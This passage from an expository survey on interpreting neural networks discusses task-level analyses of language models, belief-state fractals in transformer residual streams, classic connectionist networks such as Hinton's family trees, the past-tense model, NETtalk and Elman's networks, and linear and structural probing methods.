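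Locating that limit requires the decision McClamrock discussed when he asked how large a number a device must handle before it counts as an adder. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) places the limit where the model's rate of exact counting falls to half or below. Without such a rule, the statistical fit could place it at a drop from perfect accuracy to 95%, where the model is slightly less reliable but still counts. The first wrong answer would be a worse limit, since it depends a good deal on how many lengths one tests.

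Dai and Fan conclude that no model they tested executes the counting rule in an open-ended way. That seems fair for a model that must reply with a single number and has no aids. But a current system may still be able to count a long list by writing a short program. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

### Coherent probabilities and learning from examples

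In the studies so far, the ideal answer is a decoded message or a correct count. One can also ask whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. The probability that it will rain tomorrow and the probability that it will not must add up to 1. For any two events A and B, the axioms of probability also require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 questions of this kind in 2024, and Ku and colleagues describe the results. The sums that should have been zero were systematically off, in a way similar to people's judgements. When Zhu and Griffiths asked about the same event repeatedly, GPT-4's answers, like people's, varied most for events it gave probabilities near 0.5 and least for those near 0 or 1.

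It is less clear what the deviations imply about the training objective. The axioms describe an ideal reasoner, but GPT-4 was trained mainly to predict text that people wrote. If people's stated probabilities are incoherent, a perfect predictor of their writing would reproduce the incoherence. GPT-4 may therefore violate the axioms because it predicts human writing well. The results also depend on how the model is prompted. Ku and colleagues report that language models make almost perfectly rational choices among gambles when they reason step by step, but noisy ones when they do not, sometimes ignoring the probabilities. They treat this as a new instance of the old distinction between competence and performance.

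Other studies use the Bayesian ideal to explain in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Ku and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Wurgaft and colleagues, who asked which strategy a well-adapted learner would use. Coin tosses can illustrate two candidates. Suppose that every training sequence came from one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and that a new coin then gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. A predictor that has memorised the training coins will identify the new one as the 80% coin and put the chance of another head at 80%. A predictor that allows for coins of any bias will put it at about 60%.

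Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of tasks and modelled their predictions as a weighted average of these two strategies. The weight given to each strategy changes during training, depending on how well the strategy fits the data and how complicated it is. Memorising a long list of tasks is complicated, so a network should adopt that strategy only after enough training for the better fit to outweigh the complexity. The account closely matched the transformers' outputs throughout training, without any need to inspect their parameters. It also correctly predicted that networks would take longer to go from generalising to memorising as the variety of training tasks increased. These results are a stronger kind of success than predicting that one score will be higher than another. They were possible because the experimenters had chosen the tasks and could calculate what each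 strategy would predict.

### What a perfect predictor has to keep track of

A theory of a network's behaviour can be correct without specifying anything about its internals. Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, goes further by specifying what information about the past a perfect predictor must retain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used it to predict how activations are arranged inside transformers.

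They generated training text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple machine that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, and can only assign each state a probability. That set of probabilities is the observer's belief state. Each new token changes it by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

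Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting token x while moving from the first to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One example is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three states are S0 (about to emit the 0), S1 (about to emit the 1) and SR (about to emit the random bit). An observer who has seen no output yet gives each state a probability of 1/3.

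Suppose the first token is a 1. The machine cannot have been in S0. If it was in S1, which had a probability of 1/3 and always emits a 1, it is now in SR. If it was in SR, which had a probability of 1/3 and emits a 1 half the time, it is now in S0. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1/2. Dividing each by 1/2 gives SR a probability of 2/3 and S0 a probability of 1/3.

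Now a 0 arrives. The machine always emits a 0 from S0 and moves to S1, which contributes 1/3. It emits a 0 from SR half the time and moves to S0, which contributes half of 2/3, or 1/3. The total is 2/3, and dividing by it gives S0 and S1 a probability of 1/2 each.

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
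| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows have different beliefs but the same prediction for the next token. A network trained only to predict the next token still has reason to distinguish them, because ignoring the difference would make its predictions worse one step later. If the next token is a 0, the observer who had already seen 1, 0 knows that the machine is in S1 and that the following token must be a 1, while the observer who had seen nothing before would put the chance of a 1 at only 2/3.

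This is why Shai and colleagues expected a transformer to represent belief states as well as next-token predictions. A recurrent network carries a single summary of the past from one step to the next, and a theorem shows that if the network predicts optimally, this summary must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the whole future. The theorem does not apply directly to a transformer, which can access earlier positions at any step, so for transformers the claim was a hypothesis.

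### The fractal in the residual stream

Zero-One-Random has only a few belief states. For a harder test, Shai and colleagues used the Mess3 process, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. With the probabilities they chose, the machine stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each token matches the state the machine has just entered 85% of the time. The observer can never be certain of the state, and almost every sequence of tokens leads to a slightly different belief.

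Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, a figure whose parts resemble the whole. This happens because a given token always transforms beliefs by the same rule, so the figure contains transformed copies of itself. Researchers would be unlikely to look for this shape in a network without a theory that predicted it.

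The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers at each position, and it read up to ten tokens at a time. After training it on next-token prediction, Shai and colleagues recorded the final residual stream for every possible input. They calculated the correct belief state for each input and used linear regression to find the best formula of the form

belief ≈ W × activations + c

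where W is a table of fitted numbers and c is a fitted constant. This is a linear probe, a tool that a later section examines. It found a flat, two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional space in which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 numbers to combine might be able to fit almost any pattern, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. When they fitted the formula on a random 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%, the fractal still appeared, with a similar error. When they kept the same belief states but shuffled which input each belonged to, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, as expected if there is no relationship to find. They repeated both checks 1,000 times. The fractal also formed gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture or the random starting weights.

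In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also give different next-token predictions, so a network that represented only its predictions might produce a similar picture. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer of RRXOR can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

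If the network represents beliefs, its representations of two inputs that lead to similar beliefs should be close together, even if the next-token predictions differ. Distances between the correct belief states matched distances between the network's representations with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was only 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next-token prediction.

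However, Shai and colleagues did not find those representations in the final layer or any other single layer, only in the combined activations of all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, because the last layer only has to produce the next-token prediction, so a distinction that does not affect that prediction may disappear before then. But the theory did not predict where the beliefs would be, and a regression on all the layers has many more inputs with which to fit them. The controls described above were for the Mess3 network.

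The theory also does not require that a simple linear formula can read out the beliefs. Another researcher, Rick Goldstein, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts RRXOR perfectly, and its belief states do not have the linear arrangement. So the fractal's presence supports the theory, while the fact that it can be read out linearly is a separate discovery about networks that learn by gradient descent. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. That test would require altering the representations.

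Even so, the result is relevant to Marr's view that his levels are only loosely connected, because an analysis of the task at the top level predicted a good deal about the representations one level down. The approach also avoids much of Clark's objection to theories written in symbols. Shai and colleagues worked out which pasts a good predictor has to tell apart, then looked for any linear pattern of activations that distinguished them, without assuming that the network contains a unit for S0 or SR.

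### How attention departs from the ideal

The update rule works one token at a time, with each belief built from the one before. Attention does not work like that. It looks at all the earlier positions at once and adds up something from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best available substitute would be for a mechanism that can only add. They proposed this:

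constrained belief = starting belief + one separate correction for each token seen

The correction for a token is the change it would make to the belief about the present state if it were the only token the observer had seen. In the Zero-One-Random example, after the tokens 1 and 0, each token alone rules out the state SR, so each correction subtracts 1/3 from SR's starting probability of 1/3. Adding both corrections to the starting belief gives 2/3 for S0, 2/3 for S1 and −1/3 for SR, while the correct belief is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The numbers still add up to 1, but one is negative because adding the corrections separately counts the same evidence twice.

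Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and looked at the residual stream after attention but before the feed-forward part. They found a fractal there that closely matched the constrained formula and differed from the fractal for correct beliefs. The feed-forward part then stretched and compressed this fractal into one very close to the correct one. Without the formula, an investigator might have mistaken the intermediate fractal for a failure to learn the correct one.

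The formula also predicts how much attention the network should pay to each earlier token. If x is the probability of moving from one hidden state to each of the other two, then a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step into the past. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token two steps back has about 30% of its original influence. The trained network's attention weights fell off at this rate, and they hardly depended on which tokens were involved.

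If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative. The machine then changes state so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step, and for it again at the step after. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism, cannot produce this alternation. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head predicted these sequences less well and represented the beliefs incompletely. Adding a second head solved the problem, with one head pushing the belief towards a state and the other pushing it away. Architecture limits which solutions a network can learn, as a later section discusses, and here a short calculation identified the limit and the number of heads needed to overcome it.

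The formula described the intermediate figure well only when tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, and it predicted the wrong scale for the first two embedding vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues have no comparable formula for what the feed-forward part does, and they do not explain why gradient descent arrives at this solution.

### Where the ideal solution is unknown

Predicting a fractal requires knowing the process that generated the training data and calculating the best possible prediction from it. Shai and colleagues could do both because they wrote the process themselves, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and no one can write down the process that generates human writing. Belief states for that process would also need far more dimensions than the residual stream has. If language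 models represent anything like these belief states, they must compress them, and the theory does not yet predict what they should keep.

In Othello or chess, the position on the board contains everything about the earlier moves that affects what can happen next, so it serves as the belief state. Shai and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers have found board positions inside a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. But a full set of belief states for a real game would be too large for the network to represent, so the theory can predict that the network will represent the position, but not the geometry of that representation.

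Zhang, Li and colleagues make a more general argument about language in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*. They argue that a next-word predictor's representations correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that leave out nothing useful for predicting what comes next. For tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, whatever their order. For Zero-One-Random, the belief state is enough. The principle also applies to a novel, but an investigator has little to look for until somebody can say what the summary contains. Piotrowski and colleagues likewise leave natural language to future work.

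The *Embers* studies avoided this difficulty by predicting only which of two accuracies would be higher. For that, they needed the right answer to each question and a rough estimate of how common it was in text, which they got from word counts and from GPT-2. They chose to analyse next-word prediction because it takes up most of training, but that choice has become harder to defend as companies add more reinforcement learning. McCoy and colleagues concluded from their study of o1 that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation that has shaped a system. Outsiders often do not know which kinds were used to train a commercial model.

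## Small networks studied after training, 1986 to 1993

Backpropagation could train hidden units, but nobody had designed what those units did, so connectionists had to find out after training. They first examined small networks weight by weight, then turned to statistical methods as the networks grew. Four networks from these years became standard examples. In each case, the structure that investigators found may have come from learning, from the choice of training examples, or from the way the designers encoded people, words and sounds as numbers.

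### Two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew family trees for twelve English people and twelve Italians. The two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees contain 104 facts about twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew. One of these facts is that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

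The network receives a person and a relationship and has to turn on the output unit of everyone who has that relationship to the person. It has 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships. Each of these groups feeds its own set of six hidden units. Both sets feed a layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. The network has 576 connections in total.

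Only one input unit is on for any person, so every pair of people is equally similar in the input. Hinton chose this coding to remove any clue about which features of a person matter. He trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and held back the other four as a test. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

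Eight test answers are very few, but simple association between names cannot explain them. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one, so association would have favored a wrong answer.

Hinton drew the weights from the 24 people to the first six hidden units to see what those units did. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with a middling activation for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. None of the six coded a person's sex. This puzzled Hinton at first, but each of the twelve relationships already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the hidden units for relationships only predicted that sex.

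Most of the units ignored nationality, so the network represented each English person much like their Italian counterpart. The network's behaviour supports this reading of the weights, because in all four test cases it also slightly activated the counterpart of the right answer.

Hinton made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. The design also pushed the network towards shared features, because it had to represent 24 people with six units and the two family trees had the same structure. But Hinton did not give the network generation or family branch as a feature.

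He was careful about naming the units. He pointed out that one can list the people who turn a unit on instead of claiming that the unit means "old". He would have liked to say that the training facts implicitly contained the right way to generalise, but he knew of no general theory of how to generalise from any set of examples, which he identified with Marr's computational level. Without one, he could say only that the network's generalisations agreed with the structure that people see in family trees.

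### The past tense of English verbs

Children learning English often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, then "went" again. Many linguists took "goed" as evidence that the child has learned a rule, because nobody around her says it. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a network that makes the same kind of error without containing a rule.

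The network has no hidden layer. The sound of a verb activates some of the 460 input units, which connect directly to 460 output units that represent the sound of the past tense. All 211,600 connection weights start at zero. Training changes them in steps of 1, using the simple rule for weights that lead directly to an output unit, and also adjusts each output unit's threshold.

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the "goed" stage with a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The output should repeat the first two and replace 7 with 8 or 8 with 7, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible patterns, they made one, 1-4-7, an exception that stays the same.

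They first trained the toy network on just the exception and one regular pattern. After 20 passes, each output unit was right about 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. The 17 regular patterns strengthened the weights for swapping, and within ten passes the network was wrongly swapping the exception too. The exception had little effect on the weights until the network made few errors on the regular patterns. By 500 passes, the network got nearly everything right.

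The full network went through the same stages. Training began with ten passes through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. It then continued for 190 passes with another 410 verbs added, 334 of them regular. From about the 11th pass to the 30th, forms such as "gived" were stronger in the output than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

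Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the network on 86 rarer verbs absent from its training data, counting any form with an output strength of at least 0.2.

| Forms the network produced | Regular verbs (72) | Irregular verbs (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 48 | 1 |
| The correct one and at least one other | 12 | 2 |
| Only wrong ones | 6 | 11 |
| None strong enough to count | 6 | 0 |

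Many of the network's errors were forms a child might use, such as "catched" and "digged". The network also produced "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged", so it had learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs. Some errors were stranger, such as "membled", which it gave for "mail" along with the correct "mailed".

These results concern only the network's output. Rumelhart and McClelland did not try to interpret the full network's weights one by one. They used the toy network because its weights fit on a page.

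### What the input coding supplied

A network of this kind represents a word as a set of units that are on or off, which does not record the order of the sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. The triples for "came" are (start of word, k, a), (k, a, m) and (a, m, end of word). They also described each sound by features, such as whether it is a vowel, whether the speaker makes it at the front or back of the mouth, and whether it is voiced (made with the vocal cords vibrating).

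Each input unit stands for a combination of three features, one from each sound in a triple. The middle triple of "came" turns on 16 units, including the one for a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air. The designers then blurred the coding by also turning on most of the units that differed from these only in the feature for one neighbouring sound, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar verbs.

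Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), called coding the data the crucial step, because no network can find a pattern that its input does not encode. The regular past tense ending is "t" after a voiceless sound (the "k" in "walk"), "d" after a voiced sound (the "g" in "jog"), and an extra syllable after "t" or "d". English speakers who pronounce "Bach" with the German "ch" know that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in "t", although no ordinary English word contains that "ch". They can know this only if they class the "ch" with other voiceless sounds.

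The network's designers supplied that class. They also devoted 100 of the 460 input units to combinations of features at the end of a word, where regular verbs take their past tense ending. Training only had to strengthen the connections from the units for a final voiceless sound to the units for a final "t".

Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, made the charge more general, arguing that connectionist models of language either had representations based on linguistic rules built in or used arbitrary devices to mimic rules. They called these TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes".

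Pinker and Prince thought the coding, though helpful, was poor. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike but have no triple in common. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight) contain exactly the same triples, so the coding cannot distinguish them. The network also cannot give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, because its only input is sound and the two words sound the same.

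Rumelhart and McClelland had always acknowledged that the coding was important. They wrote that they needed features that would provide a natural basis for generalising, and claimed only that theirs were good enough for the 500 or so most common verbs. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach answered some of the objections with a new network, which had hidden layers and coded each sound by its place in a syllable. This coding replaced the triples, but people had still chosen the sound features.

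Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, look back on the dispute from the connectionist side. They agree that the input coding, the output coding and the task were specific to language, but stress that the rest of the network was generic and could have learned something else. Rule-based theories also start from features such as voicing. Pinker and Prince made the same point when they explained why linguists in the symbolic tradition put so much effort into representations.

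So the critics were right that the network did not discover voicing, but their evidence does not show that the coding contained the past-tense rule. Pinker and Prince's objection that the network could easily learn many rules found in no human language counts against that idea. If they were right, the coding allowed many rules, and the English examples determined which one the network learned.

The network is less successful as an account of how children learn. Seidenberg and Plaut list two main objections. The network relies on similarity to verbs it knows, but people can easily say "ploamphed" even though "ploamph" resembles no English verb. The dip in the network's performance also depended on suddenly adding 410 mostly regular verbs, which is unlike anything children experience. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their training exaggerated the change, but thought that a child's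 vocabulary grows abruptly enough to justify it. Seidenberg and Plaut could not say which side had won after 25 years of argument.

### How cluster analysis works

Hinton could interpret six hidden units by eye, but this is impractical with 80 units that all help represent every input. Hierarchical cluster analysis instead compares patterns of activation across all the units. Suppose a network has two hidden units that respond to five words as follows.

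| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| girl | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| rock | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| chase | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| sleep | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The procedure treats each row as a point on a graph and measures the distance between every two points. "Boy" and "girl" are closest, at 0.10, so they are joined into a group. The distance between two groups is the average over all pairs with one member in each, and a single word counts as a group of one. "Chase" and "sleep" join next, at 0.22, and then "rock" joins "boy" and "girl" at 0.32. The two remaining groups are 0.89 apart, and joining them completes a tree with the nouns on one branch and the verbs on the other.

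The procedure builds the tree without the labels "noun" and "verb", which an investigator adds after looking at it. Someone else might have called the groups "things" and "actions". The procedure also produces a tree from any numbers, even random ones, so the existence of groups alone proves nothing. The evidence is how well the groups match a distinction that the investigator did not use to make them, and how large the gaps between them are. Here the last join is at nearly three times the distance of the one before.

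### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk to turn English spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. It takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the phoneme for the middle one, using the others as context, then moves along by one letter. In their best-known experiment, in 1987, they trained it on 1,024 words from a transcript of a child talking. It reached 95% correct phonemes on those words and 78% on a later part of the transcript.

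Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, analysed a version of NETtalk with one output unit per phoneme, so no two phonemes shared any part of their output code. The original network described each phoneme by its articulatory features, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes it, so finding those features in its hidden units would not have been surprising. The version Rosenberg analysed had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 55 output units. It was trained with ten passes through about 16,000 dictionary words. In a test on 1,000 new words, it got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right.

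For each of 48 phonemes, Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations over every time the network correctly produced it. He then clustered the 48 averages, using correlation to measure similarity. The biggest division was between vowels and consonants, with only two phonemes on the wrong side. The vowels split into those made at the front of the mouth and those made at the back, and then into high and low vowels. Most consonants grouped by spelling instead, with one group holding the sounds that the letter "t" can stand for.

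The network appeared to have learned, from spelling alone, how the mouth produces vowels. Rosenberg tested this further with a related technique, factor analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few underlying quantities. Three factors predicted the textbook front-to-back position of ten vowels with a correlation of 0.96, and their height equally well. With three predictors and only ten vowels, unrelated numbers would typically give a correlation of nearly 0.6, so the fit is good but less impressive than 0.96 suggests.

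Rosenberg then ran the same analysis on the dictionary, without any network. For each vowel, he counted how often each letter spells it. Those counts predicted front-to-back position with a correlation of 0.95. English spells similar vowels in similar ways, and as far as he knew, no one had described this before. The counts predicted height less well, at 0.79, which is not statistically significant with so few vowels. He suggested that height may depend on combinations of letters, which the network can use but the counts leave out.

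The hidden units therefore contained the features, but most of their information about vowel position was also in the spelling. This comparison with the raw data is the best control in these early studies. It changed the finding from a network modeling the mouth to a network picking up patterns in English spelling.

### Nouns and verbs in a network that predicts words

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman described a network that reads one word at a time and predicts the next. At each step it copies its hidden activations into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next word. This gives the network a memory of earlier words, though no one specifies what it should store. The network had 31 input, 150 hidden, 150 context and 31 output units.

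Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, and ran them together into a stream of 27,354 words with no breaks between sentences. As in the family-tree network, each word had its own input unit, so the code for "boy" was no more similar to the code for "girl" than to the code for "chase". The network went through the stream six times.

No predictor could get every word right, because the sentences were partly random. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with the true probability of each next word. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

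Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated verbs from nouns. Verbs were further divided by whether they take an object, and nouns by whether they are animate, with smaller groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things. When Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without any more training, the surrounding words were enough to place the hidden pattern for "zog" where the pattern for "man" had been among the other words.

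Elman's program had generated the sentences from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", so the categories were built into the training data, although the network never received labels for them. Clustering the words by their neighbours in the text would have produced much the same groups. The hidden units show that a network trained only to predict will recover such categories and store them in a usable form, but they are not evidence that it would find them in ordinary English, which has no templates.

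The averages also leave out how a word's pattern varied with context, so an investigator who looked only at them could have mistaken each word for a fixed symbol. When Elman clustered the patterns for individual occurrences, those for the same word stayed together but differed by context, for example by whether a noun began or ended its sentence. This fits Smolensky's view of concepts as families of similar patterns.

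Cluster analysis also treats every hidden unit equally, although the next layer gives them different weights. A unit that varies by only 0.05 may determine the output if its outgoing weight is large, even when a unit that varies widely has no effect. The tree shows that the activations differ between nouns and verbs, but not whether the network's predictions depend on that difference.

### Following a sentence through the hidden units

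In 1991 Elman used principal component analysis to show how the state of a network with 70 hidden units changes as it processes words, which a tree of word averages cannot show. As Rosenberg explains, the first principal component is the weighted combination of measurements that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. Each later component accounts for as much as possible of the variation that remains.

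In the five-word example, the first component is roughly unit 1 minus unit 2. It accounts for about 99% of the variation, so one number per word would be enough to plot all five words. With 70 hidden units, an investigator can plot the value of one component after each word to trace the sentence as a path.

Elman's new sentences had relative clauses, and their verbs had to agree with their subjects. The network learned them only after training on simpler sentences. In "boy who boys chase chases boy", the network has to retain the fact that the main subject is singular through the inner clause. Elman compared this sentence's path with that of a sentence that differed only in having a plural main subject. The paths separated along the second component and stayed apart through the inner clause, as expected if the network was holding the subject's number until the main verb.

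To see how the network kept track of clauses inside clauses, Elman plotted the first principal component against the eleventh. The eleventh accounts for very little of the variation, so an investigator who kept only the largest few would have missed it. Elman knew what to look for because he had written the grammar, but with 70 components to search and a different pair for each question, some plots will look meaningful by chance.

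### Damaging a trained network

Neuropsychologists learn about the brain by studying people with brain injuries, and connectionists could study networks similarly by damaging them deliberately. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts to all of NETtalk's weights. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction made little difference, and larger ones reduced its accuracy gradually. A damaged network also relearned faster than it had first learned. These results indicate that the network's knowledge was spread over many connections, but they reveal little about what any of those connections did.

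In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged different parts of a network they had trained to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leads people to misread a word as one with a related meaning, such as "apricot" for "peach", and also to confuse words that look alike. Wherever they damaged the network, it made both kinds of error. This suggests that a single injury could cause both, although it would be natural to assume two, one to the processing of letters and another to the processing of meaning.

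The network settled on a meaning through repeated interaction among its units, so damage in one place affected the result everywhere. The errors that follow the removal of part of a network may therefore be a poor guide to what that part does.

### Whether a working network is a theory

Michael McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) questioned whether any of this work explained anything. His main example was a network by Mark Seidenberg and McClelland that was trained on 2,897 one-syllable words and pronounced about 97% of them correctly. It also matched many facts about how quickly people read different words. McCloskey argued that such a network is neither a theory of reading nor a simulation of one.

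Someone given a sealed box that read aloud exactly as people do would still not know how people read, and opening the box would not help if it contained thousands of weights that nobody could interpret. Seidenberg and McClelland could say in general terms that their network stores regularities of spelling and sound in its weights, and they could list every weight. McCloskey wanted an account between these two levels of detail, explaining which regularities the network had learned, how it represented them and how it used them to pronounce a particular word.

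McCloskey denied that the networks could even demonstrate specific theoretical points. Seidenberg and McClelland had presented their network as reading without a mental dictionary, but to be sure of that, one would need to know that training had not produced something equivalent among the hidden units. McCloskey suggested treating networks as biologists treat animal models. Researchers can do experiments on a mouse with a disease that they cannot do on patients, and these may lead to a theory of the disease, though the mouse itself is not one.

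Seidenberg replied in 1993 that the theory was a set of general principles about learning and representation, not the network alone. The network was used to test these principles, which applied to many tasks besides reading. Seidenberg and Plaut add that building a model forces theorists to be specific, and can show that a mechanism works when few would have believed it could. Before 1986, it seemed almost logically necessary that "baked" and "took" required separate mechanisms, a rule for the first and memory for the second.

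The connectionists have the better case on that last point. The past-tense network passed all its verbs through a single layer of weights. This is clear from its design, so the network did show that a single mechanism can produce regular and irregular forms, even though no one could interpret its 211,600 weights. McCloskey's objection does hold for the claim about the mental dictionary, because that claim concerns what the network learned in training.

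His demand for an account of what the network learned and how it used it was reasonable, and Hinton came closest to meeting it. Hinton could name features that the hidden units had learned, explain why they did not encode sex, and point to errors that fitted the explanation. It helped that the network had only 576 connections and that he had drawn the family trees himself.

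## Reading information out of activations

Rosenberg and Elman grouped activations first and named the groups afterwards. With larger networks, researchers more often start by choosing a property, such as a word's part of speech, and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. It is harder to tell whether the network itself extracted that information or uses it.

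### Training a probe

An investigator who wants to know whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs starts with sentences in which someone has labelled every word. She runs them through the network, leaves its weights alone, and saves that layer's activations for each word. She then trains a probe, usually a linear one:

predicted probabilities = softmax(W × activations + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts W and b to reduce a loss, usually the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

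For the five words in the cluster analysis example, a probe with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts unit 2 from unit 1. This gives 0.8 for "boy", 0.3 for "rock" and −0.8 for "chase", with every noun above zero and every verb below. A score of 0.3 gives "rock" a 57% probability of being a noun. Multiplying both weights by five raises the probability to 82%. This lowers the loss, so training pushes the weights in that direction.

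A layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of units. With more units than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so the investigator tests it on examples she held back. She also compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

### A linguist's tree in activation space

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) took its labels from a competence theory, dependency grammar, in which every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, and these links form a tree. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are adjacent, but they are four links apart in the tree, connected through "to", "went" and "chef". "Chef" is only one link from "was", and the chef is the one who has no food. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about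 the work, explains why this structure could be useful for language modelling. The next sentence is much more likely to say that the chef stocks up and returns to the restaurant than that the chef finds the shop empty and tries another.

Hewitt and Manning asked whether activations place words at distances that match the tree. An activation vector carries much besides syntax, so they looked for a linear map, B, that picks out a part of the space where the distances match. The squared distance between two words after applying B is

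d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

where h_i and h_j are the two words' activation vectors. In other words, one subtracts the vectors, multiplies the result by B, and adds up the squares of the numbers that come out. Training chooses the B that minimises

sum over sentences of (1/n²) × sum over word pairs of | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d_T is the number of links between two words in the tree.

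They used squared distances because these worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. Suppose each link is a step of length 1 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If "was" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), then "chef" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "store" to "was" is 4, the number of links between them. Ordinary distances cannot match every tree. If three words all depend on a fourth, each pair of them is two links apart, so the fourth word would have to lie halfway between every pair, which is impossible.

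Hewitt and Manning probed ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, using trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper sentences. To recover a tree, they connected all the words of a sentence by the set of links with the smallest total predicted distance. These links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained another probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which also identifies the root, the one word that depends on no other.

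| Activations | Links correct | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, mixed by an untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

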